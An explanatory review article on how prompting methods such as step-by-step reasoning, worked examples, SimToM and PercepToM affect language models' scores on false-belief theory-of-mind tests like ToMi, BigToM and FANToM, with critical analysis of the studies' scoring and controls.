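# Prompting and perspective-taking methods for theory of mind in large language models

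## False-belief questions and the ways to prompt a language model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others and to reason from them. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff's 1978 paper *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, which says that an individual has a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself ...". People rely on it constantly, such as when a woman thinks a colleague does not yet know that a meeting has moved and tells him.

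Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict the next word by training on huge amounts of text, and they can answer questions about a story. Since about 2022, researchers have used such questions to test how well the models handle other people's beliefs. The scores depend heavily on the prompt, which is the text the model receives. The same model can fail a question under one wording and pass it under another, so researchers have designed prompts specifically for these questions. Some prompts supply written reasoning or ask the model for it. Others have the model work out what a character knows before answering questions about that character.

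### The Sally-Anne story

The usual test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 for work with children. In the best-known version, from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The test question is where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

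Sally will look for the marble in the basket, since she did not see Anne move it to the box. This is a false-belief question because Sally's belief no longer matches the facts, so the marble's actual location is the wrong answer. Children answer correctly from about the age of four, according to Leslie (1994).

If Sally instead stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble, the right answer to the same question is the box. This matching true-belief question serves as a control.

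Both questions are first-order, since they are about one person's belief about the world. A second-order question is about one person's belief about another person's belief, such as "Where does Anne think that Sally will look?" In the original story the answer is again the basket, because Anne knows that Sally was out. The first- and second-order answers differ if Sally secretly watches through the window, because she will then look in the box while Anne still expects her to look in the basket.

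### Answering from the facts

When language models get the original story wrong, they typically answer "the box", reporting where the marble is instead of where Sally thinks it is. Their input includes the part of the story that Sally missed, and nothing in the question's wording excludes it. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) call this wrong answer the "omniscient-view" belief in *FANToM*.

A model that answers only from the facts will get every true-belief question right, because the character's belief matches the facts. If Sally watched the marble go into the box, the model can answer "the box" without tracking what Sally believes. The same method gets every false-belief question wrong. The table gives the scores that four simple ways of answering would earn on a test with equal numbers of each type of question.

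| Way of answering | True-belief questions | False-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the place where the marble is now | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Name the place where the marble was first | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Guess between the two places | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Name the place where Sally last saw the marble | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An average of 50% can therefore result from a consistent mistake, and a high score on false-belief questions alone proves little, since a model could get one by always naming the first location. A false-belief score well below 50% is more informative than one near 50%. Guessing would not produce it, so something must be steering the model to the wrong answer. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites a score of 12.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model from OpenAI, on one group of two-option false-belief questions.

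### Zero-shot prompts, step-by-step instructions and worked examples

A zero-shot prompt gives the story and the question with no solved examples. For the story about Sally, the prompt might start with a line asking the model to read the scenario, followed by the story and the question "Where will Sally look for her marble?" The model may answer "the box" or "the basket" without first writing anything about what Sally saw.

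A step-by-step instruction adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" where the answer should begin. The model then tends to write out its reasoning before answering, for example "Sally put the marble in the basket. She left, and Anne moved it. Sally does not know this, so she will look in the basket." This written reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, can affect the answer because a language model produces text one piece at a time and uses everything written so far as input for the next piece. When the model chooses between basket and box, its input therefore includes the words "Sally does not know this."

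A model's reasoning may also lead it to answer from the facts rather than from what the character believes. *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey, 2023) includes an answer about a girl, Sarah, whose sister moves her shoes while she is out shopping. The model retold the events correctly and in order but did not consider whether Sarah knew about the move. It concluded that she would not assume her shoes were where she had left them, "as they were moved by her sister".

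Worked examples are solved questions placed in the prompt before the real one. In one example that Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey used, some girls leave ice cream in the freezer and go to bed, and the ice cream melts when the power fails overnight. The question is whether the girls believe, when they get up, that it has melted. The example then gives the reasoning (they were asleep, so they do not know about the power cut) and the answer, which is no. A prompt for the Sally-Anne story would contain one or two such examples, then Sally's story and the question about the marble. Although the examples don't mention marbles or baskets, the model can copy their pattern of reasoning, which is to find out what the character missed and answer without using that information.

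Worked examples can also give only the question and the correct answer, without the reasoning. Sally's prompt would then show that the girls do not believe the ice cream has melted, but not why. A prompt can also combine methods by including reasoning in the examples and adding the step-by-step phrase after the final question.

Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it turns input into output. Given weights θ and a prompt x, the model assigns each possible answer y a probability p(y | x, θ). A new prompt changes x but not θ. With a chain of thought, the model first generates the reasoning r from x, then draws its answer from p(y | x, r, θ), with θ unchanged. Researchers speak of "in-context learning" when examples in a prompt improve the answers, but the effect is gone if the next prompt omits the examples. Fine-tuning, which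 is further training on new data, does change θ. So do the methods that produce reasoning models, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes as models that further training has taught to write out reasoning before they respond.

### ToMi, BigToM and FANToM

Most of the prompting experiments draw their questions from a few test sets. The oldest, ToMi, appeared in 2019. A rule-based program generates each story by choosing characters, an object and some containers, then combining short sentences about them. For example, two people enter a cellar, the slippers are in the crate, one of them moves the slippers, and the other leaves. The program also adds irrelevant remarks, such as someone liking the pumpkin, so that a model can't get the answer from the order of the sentences. The questions ask where the object is or was, where a character will look for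 it, or where one character thinks another will look. Each question has two possible answers, the object's first location and its last, so chance accuracy is 50%.

BigToM has more natural stories. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) began with a template of the causes in a false-belief story: what a character wants, what she perceives, what she believes, and what event changes the situation. They had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, write a sentence for each slot, then assembled the sentences into stories. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The question about Noor's belief is a true-belief question if she sees the swap and a false-belief question if she does not. The 200 templates, each in 25 versions, yield 5,000 items with two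 answer options each, so chance is again 50%.

Gandhi and colleagues count a false-belief answer as a success only if the model also passes the true-belief version of the same story. They do this because a model that overlooked the swap would still correctly say that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of the pairs. GPT-4 wrote the stories, which might favour it, so the researchers had Claude 2 write a second set. GPT-4 scored about as well on that set.

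FANToM tests models on 256 conversations in which characters join and leave while the others keep talking. Kim and colleagues had an OpenAI model write the conversations, and human annotators checked them. In one, Kailey goes to fetch a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. When asked what breed Kailey would think the dog is, a model should answer that she does not know, so the test is often more about recognising ignorance than about false belief in the strict sense. The benchmark has about 10,000 questions, which test each piece of information in several forms: free answer, a choice of two options (chance is 50%), yes or no, and a list of everyone who knows. A list counts as correct only if it names exactly the right people, which makes a lucky guess unlikely. Kim and colleagues call a model's theory of mind "illusory" when it passes one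 form of question but fails another that depends on the same knowledge. Graduate students answered every question correctly in 87.5% of the question sets, but their sets left out the free-answer and yes-or-no forms.

### The dispute of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues reported poor results for GPT-3, one of the largest English-language models of the day, in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*. GPT-3 could follow the stories in ToMi, answering 90 to 100% of the factual questions correctly, but it answered only 55 to 60% of the questions about characters' beliefs correctly. The prompts included up to 24 solved examples, which gave answers without reasoning, but using more than four made no substantial difference. With four examples, the model tended to answer with the object's latest location, which helped it on true-belief questions. The researchers concluded that building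 ever larger models was probably not the best way to create socially aware AI.

A few months later, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported the opposite. In the March 2023 version of his paper, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, GPT-3.5 solved 90% of 40 false-belief tasks and GPT-4 solved 95%, while models from before 2020 solved almost none. He suggested that an ability resembling theory of mind had arisen as a by-product of better language skills.

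In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to Kosinski's stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, so she should expect chocolate, and GPT-3.5 answered accordingly. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to Sam believing that it held chocolate. The model attributed a false belief to someone who could see the popcorn, which is the reverse of the error on the Sally-Anne story.

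Kosinski's original tasks lacked true-belief controls, which he added in 2023. In the revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, each task consists of a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and a reversed version of all four, and a model must answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve it. The GPT-3.5 version that had scored 90% fell to 20%, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds. The stricter scoring explains part of the drop, since a model that gets each prompt right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would solve only about 19% of the tasks (0.9^16 ≈ 0.185). A score of 20% is therefore consistent with answering most of the individual prompts correctly, but not with the near-mastery that the 90% suggested. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still cites Kosinski for an accuracy of 93% on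 false-belief tasks for this GPT-3.5 version.

Prompting research entered this debate in April 2023, when Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey pointed out that the studies critical of the models had used either zero-shot prompts or, in the case of Sap and colleagues, examples without step-by-step reasoning. The low scores might therefore have come as much from the prompts as from the models. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey tested this with worked examples that spelled out the reasoning. Later that year, Wilf and colleagues tried a different method, SimToM, in which the model first picks out the events a character knows about and then answers from those alone.

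## Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey tested four OpenAI models: the then-new GPT-4 and three versions of GPT-3.5 (Davinci-2, Davinci-3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo). Each model answered questions about 16 theory-of-mind stories and 16 control stories about photographs, maps and other records. Both sets came from brain-imaging research, where psychologists use them to locate the brain areas involved in thinking about other minds. In one control story, an architect receives a photocopy of a floor plan that lacks the kitchen door, and the door is added to the original the next day. The model must say whether the architect's copy shows the door. As in a false-belief story, the answer depends on outdated information, but the model doesn't have to reason about what anyone believes.

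### Four prompts for Sarah's shoes

In one story, Sarah leaves her shoes under her dress before going shopping, and her sister later puts them under the bed. The zero-shot prompt contained the story and a question whose correct answer is yes: "When Sarah gets ready, does she assume her shoes are under her dress?"

A second prompt was identical except that the answer began with "Let's think step by step". A third put two worked examples before Sarah's story. One was the story about the melted ice cream. In the other, Anne leaves lasagna in a blue dish, and Ian eats it and refills the dish with spaghetti. In the written reasoning, Anne doesn't know about the spaghetti because she was not there. The fourth prompt combined the worked examples with the step-by-step phrase, which began every answer, including those in the examples.

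Each model answered each question 20 times, starting afresh each time, for a total of 320 theory-of-mind answers per model and prompt. The researchers marked the answers by hand. They also recruited 125 adults online, who had 18 seconds to read each story before the question appeared on a new screen. The participants answered 87% of the theory-of-mind questions and 86% of the control questions correctly.

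| Model | Zero-shot prompt | Worked examples and step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci-2 | about 68% | no improvement |
| Davinci-3 | about 63% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | about 50% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 100% |

The step-by-step instruction alone added 10 points for GPT-4 and 6 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Worked examples alone added 25 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the two together added 41, more than the sum of their separate effects.

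Davinci-2 was the only one of the four models that OpenAI had not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide further training. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey suggest that this training may be what lets a model make use of such prompts. That is possible, but a single model without the training is weak evidence.

### The four stories behind GPT-4's gain

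GPT-4's rise from 79% to 100% looks like a general improvement, but it came from a quarter of the stories. For a follow-up experiment, Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey picked out the stories that GPT-4 got wrong with the zero-shot prompt. There were four, with a mean accuracy of 0.16. If GPT-4 answered the other 12 perfectly, its overall accuracy would be

(12 + 4 × 0.16) / 16 = 12.64 / 16 = 0.79,

which is the score it got. So the prompts had almost nothing to improve in the other 12 stories.

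In one of the four examples, Lisa leaves Jacob asleep on the beach, a wave wakes him, and the question is whether Lisa still believes he is asleep. In another, a cashier mishears Jill's usual order and makes a mocha, and the question is whether Jill expects the drink to taste like a mocha. A third is about tulips that bloom while their owner is at work. In the last, a man sees a car in the drive and a dark bedroom and has to guess whether Amy is ill.

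Similarly, Davinci-3 got six of the 16 stories wrong on every run. Getting the other ten right every time would give 62.5%, almost exactly its zero-shot score.

The statistical tests treat each of the 20 runs as if it were a separate participant, so they do not account for how few stories were used. On that basis, GPT-4's gain is highly significant (p < 0.001). This is good evidence that the prompts changed GPT-4's answers to these particular stories, but much weaker evidence about other stories. If each story is counted once, four improved and none clearly got worse, and four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

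### Worked examples that contain no beliefs

A model might improve by copying the reasoning in the examples. Both examples follow the pattern "this person was away when it happened, so they don't know", and the same pattern solves Sarah's story. To test for copying, Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey reran the stories that GPT-4 and Davinci-3 had failed, this time with examples that never mention a belief. One pair was about records, such as an explorer's map of an island that has since mostly flooded. The other pair called for ordinary inference. In one of these, Lucy accidentally takes her roommate's lunch to work, and the conclusion is that the roommate will have no lunch of her own.

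Both kinds of example raised both models' accuracy on the theory-of-mind stories. The lunch example is the better evidence against copying. The map example resembles a false-belief story, since the right answer in both comes from how things used to be. A model could carry that pattern over from maps to people, whereas the example about Lucy's lunch offers no such shortcut. One weakness is that the researchers used only stories the models had failed, so the scores had little room to fall.

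They also tested the reverse, putting the theory-of-mind examples and the step-by-step instruction before eight new stories about ordinary inference, such as whether a cake will burn. Davinci-3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo improved again, Davinci-2 again did not, and GPT-4 already had a perfect score.

These results are evidence against the model simply copying the examples, but they also make it hard to tell whether theory of mind specifically has improved. If an example about a lunchbox helps with false-belief questions, and a false-belief example helps with a question about a burnt cake, the simplest explanation is that the examples get the model to write out its reasoning, which helps with many kinds of question. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey say much the same, and leave open whether theory of mind is one case of a more general ability to draw inferences.

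### Problems with the questions and the marking

Five of the 16 theory-of-mind questions ask what a character will see or find, not what the character believes. In one, a bear drinks the soda from a cooler at night, and the model is asked whether the campers will find the cooler empty in the morning. They will, and a model that ignores the campers' minds will still get this right. All four of GPT-4's failures were on the other 11 questions, so its zero-shot accuracy on those was about 69% (7.64 / 11). This makes the starting point lower and the gain larger than in the headline figures.

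The lack of matching true-belief questions is more serious. No version of Sarah's story has her watching while her sister moves the shoes. A prompt that made a model assume characters never know about changes would therefore raise the score, and the experiment could not separate this from better reasoning about beliefs. Copying the final word of the examples would not have worked, because both examples end in "no" and half of the 16 questions have the correct answer "yes".

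Hedged answers were also difficult to mark. The researchers marked an answer correct if it said that Sarah's assumption was unclear and depended on whether her sister had told her, but incorrect if it said only that the matter was unclear. Most of these borderline cases came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose low starting score was largely due to replies that the story did not give enough information. Some of its 41-point gain must therefore come from committing to an answer. Davinci-2 started higher, but it stated its wrong answers more confidently and made more errors in its reasoning. The researchers conclude that Davinci-2's higher score does not show that it was better at theory of mind, and they published all the raw answers so that others could check the marking.

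The stories had been public since 2011, so the models may have seen them in training. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey reply that their finding is about the change in scores between prompts, and that they wrote the prompts themselves. They add that the control stories appeared in the same publications, yet the models' scores on the two sets followed different patterns, and that the step-by-step reasoning was not in the training data. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison between prompts, but a weaker defence of the 100% score, since a helpful prompt could also help a model use something it had already seen.

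The comparison with people is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract sets GPT-4's scores beside the human 87%, but according to the supplement, a direct quantitative comparison "is not warranted" because the testing conditions were so different. The participants saw the story briefly and had to answer from memory, while the models had access to the text throughout.

### Chain of thought on altered stories

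*Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* (Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues, February 2026) tests models on less familiar stories. It uses seven hand-written false-belief scenarios, with up to ten alterations of each. Half of the alterations, such as making a container transparent, follow Ullman. The new ones include a known trickster who gives the character misleading information, and an object that changes by itself while the character is away.

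The researchers tested six open models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3 70B. They left out reasoning models because they could not control the form of those models' reasoning. The prompts included one example to show the format. In one condition the models answered directly, and in the other they first wrote what the character believed after each sentence of the story. The table gives average accuracy across the six models.

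| Type of story | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| A trickster gives misleading information | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| Irrelevant details added | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| The character cannot understand the label | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| The object is "on" something instead of "in" it | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| The object changes by itself | 55.7% | 43.6% |
| The character infers the contents from others' feelings | 37.6% | 25.5% |
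| All stories, including types not listed | 49.9% | 53.8% |

Chain of thought added 22 points on the unaltered stories but only 4 overall, and it lowered accuracy on four of the ten alterations. Nickel and colleagues suggest that a detail from early in the story, such as a character being unable to read, may lose influence as the model writes more text. The written reasoning still seemed to matter for the answers, since correct reasoning and correct answers tended to occur together, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.58 depending on the model.

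The individual figures are rough. Scores such as 92.9%, or 13 out of 14, suggest that each model answered at most about 14 false-belief questions of each type, so one answer could change its score by seven percentage points or more. The models are also old. Still, most of the 2023 stories were the ordinary kind, in which someone is away and misses an event, and chain of thought helped Nickel and colleagues' models a great deal on such stories.

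### Reasoning models

Reasoning models need no step-by-step instruction. Their developers train them largely on problems whose answers a program can check. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) compares several of these models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1. The most useful comparison is between two versions of Anthropic's Claude, one with thinking turned on and one with it turned off.

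Claude answered every question about the standard Sally-Anne stories correctly both with and without thinking, so these stories could not show a difference. The researchers then wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, to make it less likely that the models had seen them in training. On 14 questions about seven of these stories, Claude scored 10 points with thinking and 7 without.

The scoring obscures part of the difference between Claude's results with and without thinking. An answer could earn half a point if the reasoning came close, or if the model corrected itself when the researchers asked "Why?" They asked Claude this only when thinking was off, because with thinking on they could read a summary of its reasoning. Without thinking, Claude got full marks on 4 questions and half marks on 6. With thinking, it got full marks on 10 and no marks on the other 4.

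In one of the stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes the label himself, and then reads "nike shoes" on it. With thinking turned off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, because the label would override his memory. Asked why, it changed its answer to toys. De Haan and colleagues take cases like this as a sign that the model could solve the problem but did not reliably find the right reasoning, and that thinking mainly makes it more reliable.

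The four questions that Claude got wrong in both versions belong to two stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, the flower is in plain view on the suitcase, so he should think it is there. With thinking on, Claude went through the events in order, called the story "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The other story replaces the chest and suitcase with a transparent bag and an aquarium, and Claude made the same mistake. None of the other models solved either story, although GPT-5 got half marks on the second.

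Claude made these errors with thinking on and off, so thinking neither caused nor corrected them. With thinking on, Claude also gave a familiar argument for the wrong answer. De Haan and colleagues think the stories are hard because the reader has to picture the room. The wording may also be partly to blame, because the story states that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and a reader could reasonably take "will look for" to mean the first place he turns to.

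De Haan and colleagues also found that reasoning models sometimes take a character's perspective without being told to. In a story about school friends, Hannah says that Ama thinks Matthias has a crush on Hannah. The question is whether Ama thought that Matthias believed Hannah liked him. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude separated what Hannah said about Ama's thoughts from what Ama thought, noted that nothing in the story supported the claim, and answered no. SimToM prompts models to reason in a similar way, although a summary of a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

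### Longer reasoning and true-belief questions

De Haan and colleagues included few true-belief questions, but they draw on a study that included many, Kim, Sclar and colleagues' *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025). That study used a reworded version of ToMi and reported results for true-belief and false-belief questions separately. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini have a reasoning-effort setting, which made it possible to compare the same model at different levels of effort.

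| Model and effort | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini went from mediocre to almost perfect on false-belief questions, but its average score did not improve. At high effort, it scored far below the 50% chance level on true-belief questions. Its results were close to how a model would score if it always named the object's first location, as if every character had missed the move. More effort improved o1's score on true-belief questions, but that score stayed just below chance.

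A step-by-step instruction had a milder version of the same effect on GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. GPT-4o's score rose 37.5 points on false-belief questions and fell 22.5 points on true-belief ones. The 2023 experiment could not rule out a similar loss because it had no true-belief questions.

It is less clear whether longer reasoning is harmful in itself. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three test sets. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state, and worse on ToMATO, which uses conversations. Results were mixed on HiToM, whose questions go up to the fourth order (what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks). OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest, while effort made little difference on the other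 two sets. The researchers conclude that long deliberation hurts performance on complex questions of this kind.

At least some of this may simply reflect a limit on output length. Gong and colleagues generally limited the models' output to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text), or roughly 8,000 characters in English. R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so many of them may have hit the limit before reaching a conclusion. The limit could also explain why a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. They read this as a benefit of moderate reasoning, but the score could equally have risen because the model had room to finish its answer.

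Listing the answer options also affected accuracy. When the researchers removed the list of up to 15 options from HiToM, R1's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and its reasoning became more orderly. With the list, its reasoning had often jumped between options in search of one it could justify. Removing the list lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B without reasoning from 55.7% to 51.0%.

Newer models seem to depend less on how much they reason, at least on simple questions. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 assigned almost 100% probability to the correct container at low, medium and high effort, while the older GPT-4o-mini assigned it 12 to 35%.

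*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) tests how 28 models act on a teammate's beliefs instead of asking them about those beliefs. In a team game, a model that knows what is in a container can choose to tell a teammate. Telling is useful if the teammate is wrong about the contents and has to answer a question about them, but pointless if the teammate is already right. Models that could write out their reasoning before acting did better, and their biggest advantage was in staying silent when there was no reason to speak, including when the teammate's belief was already true. On ToMi, by contrast, more reasoning made o3-mini worse at recognising that a character was right.

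## Working out what a character knows before answering

A step-by-step instruction doesn't specify what the model should reason about. Wilf and colleagues designed SimToM to direct the model to what the character knows. They based the method on simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by first imagining themselves in the other person's position, with that person's beliefs and goals, and then answering questions about that person as they would from that position.

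### Two calls for Liam's radish

SimToM calls the model twice for each question. In the first call, the model gets the story and a character's name, and lists the events the character knows about. In the second, it gets this list instead of the story, along with the question and a line telling it that it is the character. Researchers call the technique event hiding because the model no longer sees what the character missed.

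One ToMi story has six events:

1. Liam enters the front yard.
2. Jackson enters the front yard.
3. Owen enters the front yard.
4. The radish is in the crate.
5. Liam leaves the front yard.
6. Owen moves the radish to the bottle.

The model must say whether Liam will look for the radish in the crate or the bottle. Liam is in the yard until event 5, so a correct filter deletes event 6 and keeps the rest. The crate is then the only location on the list, so the model can read off the answer.

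The filter can also remove events that the character knows about. When Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, ran SimToM on this story with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model kept only events 1 and 5. It correctly deleted Owen's move, but it also deleted the sentence that placed the radish in the crate. The answering call included only Liam's arrival and departure, not the original story, so the model could not correct the mistake and chose the bottle.

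### SimToM's false-belief scores

Wilf and colleagues tested four models from 2023 on 1,000 ToMi questions and 800 BigToM questions. The table gives accuracy on the false-belief questions, where chance is 50%. The Llama models often declined to answer, which lowered their scores.

| Model | ToMi, zero-shot | ToMi, step-by-step | ToMi, SimToM | BigToM, zero-shot | BigToM, step-by-step | BigToM, SimToM |
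|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.25% | 24.0% | 40.0% | 47.5% | 31.5% | 70.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 39.25% | 16.5% | 35.5% | 41.25% | 52.25% | 61.75% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.25% | 34.0% | 81.0% | 41.0% | 56.25% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4 | 25.5% | 74.25% | 87.75% | 89.0% | 93.25% | 92.0% |

SimToM did not always improve scores. On BigToM, GPT-4 scored slightly lower with SimToM than with the step-by-step instruction, although there was little room to improve and the stories had been generated by GPT-4. Llama 2 13B scored lower on ToMi with SimToM than with a zero-shot prompt.

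Some of the gains on false-belief questions also came with losses on true-belief ones. Llama 2 7B gained 23 points on BigToM's false-belief questions but lost almost 16 on the true-belief ones, so its average rose by less than 4 points. On ToMi, GPT-4's true-belief accuracy fell from 90.75% to 81.75%, but its average across the two question types still rose from about 58% to 85%.

Most of GPT-4's gain from SimToM over the step-by-step instruction came from first-order questions, on which it scored 2% with a zero-shot prompt, 63% with the step-by-step instruction and 95% with SimToM. On second-order false-belief questions, the step-by-step instruction scored higher, with 85.5% against SimToM's 80.5%. This makes sense, since SimToM filters the story for only one character. If the question were where Owen thinks Liam will look, the filter would keep everything Owen saw, including the radish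 being moved by Owen himself. The model would still have to work out that Liam didn't see the move.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo, SimToM's 47-point advantage over step-by-step prompting on ToMi is less impressive than it looks. SimToM's filtering prompt for this benchmark includes three rules that the step-by-step prompt lacks: characters know what they do themselves, they know what happens in a room while they are there, and they don't know what happens there after they leave. When Wilf and colleagues added these rules to the step-by-step prompt, its false-belief score rose from 34.0% to 78.75%, about two points below SimToM's.

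Wilf and colleagues conclude that the rules do not give SimToM an unfair advantage. That is reasonable for the average over all question types, which rose only from 64.1% to 66.6% because the model got worse at true-belief and factual questions. On false-belief questions, however, the rules account for nearly all of the difference. The rules also fit simulation theory poorly and are closer to its main rival, theory-theory, which holds that people understand others by applying general knowledge, such as the fact that people see what is in front of them.

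### Changing one part of SimToM at a time

Wilf and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to test which parts of the method matter.

| Version | ToMi, false belief | BigToM, false belief |
|---|---|---|
| SimToM | 81.0% | 70.5% |
| Both steps in one prompt | 58.75% | 50.75% |
| Two calls, with generic reasoning in the first | 31.75% | 37.25% |
| Three solved filtering examples added | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| Filtering by human annotators | 96% | 96% |

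Putting both steps in one prompt tests whether the separate answering call matters, because the full story is still in the prompt when the model answers. Accuracy fell by about 20 points on both sets, and the model often went back to answering from the facts. Answering from the facts cannot explain the whole drop, because it gives the right answer on BigToM's true-belief questions, and accuracy on those also fell, from 92.75% to 58.75%. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have handled the long two-part instruction badly.

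The version with generic reasoning tests whether making two calls helps by itself. The model reasoned step by step in the first call and used that reasoning to answer in the second. It did far worse than with SimToM, so SimToM's benefit depends on what the model does in the first call.

Adding solved examples tests whether better filtering leads to better answers. Answers did improve, especially on BigToM, but the researchers also rewrote the instructions. The new BigToM prompt has the model find the sentence that describes the change, decide whether the character notices it, and then cut the story. The 20-point gain could come from the examples, the clearer procedure or both.

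In the last version, four paid annotators filtered each story down to what the character knew, without seeing the questions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo answered from their lists. It scored 96%, which suggests that most of SimToM's false-belief errors came from the filtering step, although people had done the perspective-taking for the model.

Even with human filtering, accuracy over all ToMi questions was only 82%. False-belief and true-belief questions each make up two fifths of that set, and factual questions make up the rest. If the model got every factual question right, as it did with SimToM, its true-belief accuracy was

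(5 × 82 − 2 × 96 − 100) / 2 = 59%.

Event hiding helps little with these questions, because if a character saw the object move, both locations stay on the list and the model still has to choose between them.

### Where event hiding breaks down

Event hiding requires an all-knowing narrator who states everything the character knows. The stories in ToMi and BigToM have one, so the model can find the character's perspective by deleting sentences. But in everyday texts, people know things that the writer never mentions.

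Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions from CosmosQA, which uses real-world texts such as blog posts. One question was why the writer's love interest had not replied to a message. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a perspective for this person that mentioned "other priorities such as schoolwork". The guess was correct, though the only hint was a passing mention of studying. In other cases the model invented details, and once it based a whole perspective on a premise that was not in the question. These inventions are hard to catch because the model then treats them as part of the text when it answers.

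SimToM also needs the character's name. Wilf and colleagues took it from the first word of each BigToM story and the third word of each ToMi question, which works only because the wording is regular. When the answer to a FANToM question is a list of everyone who knows something, there is no single character to filter for.

Models also have difficulty inferring a belief from an action. If Noor throws the milk away, she has probably noticed the swap. BigToM includes such questions, but Wilf and colleagues left them out. Lin, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested four models on them in *Constrained Reasoning Chains for Enhancing Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models*, and SimToM scored below the step-by-step instruction with all four. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, SimToM scored 41.0% and the step-by-step instruction 47.5%, counting a story as correct only if the model got both the true-belief and false-belief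 versions right. Lin and colleagues' own method, which has the model infer the character's desire and action before the belief, scored 70.0%.

### PercepToM: asking who perceived each event

In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) divide the filtering between the model and an ordinary program. In their method, PercepToM, the model lists who perceived each event. The program then keeps only the events that have the character in question listed, and the model answers from those. In the radish story, the model should list Jackson and Owen beside event 6, and the program would then remove that event for Liam.

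Jung and colleagues chose this division because models were fairly good at identifying who perceived what, with an average accuracy of 78% on ToMi and 93% on FANToM, but much worse at using that information. Claude 3 Sonnet answered only 38% of ToMi's false-belief questions correctly when it had the full story with the correct list of who perceived each event. It scored 99% when the program used the same lists to remove the events the character had missed.

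PercepToM raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on ToMi's false-belief questions from 78% to 100%, and GPT-4o's score on FANToM's false-belief scenarios from 1.7% to 56.6%. The FANToM measure requires correct answers to five forms of question about the same information. However, Llama 3 70B's score on ToMi's false-belief questions fell from 80.3% to 74.4%, and GPT-4o did better on those questions with a step-by-step instruction (98.7%) than with PercepToM (91.5%). Jung and colleagues tested the method only on the five models that were best at listing perceivers.

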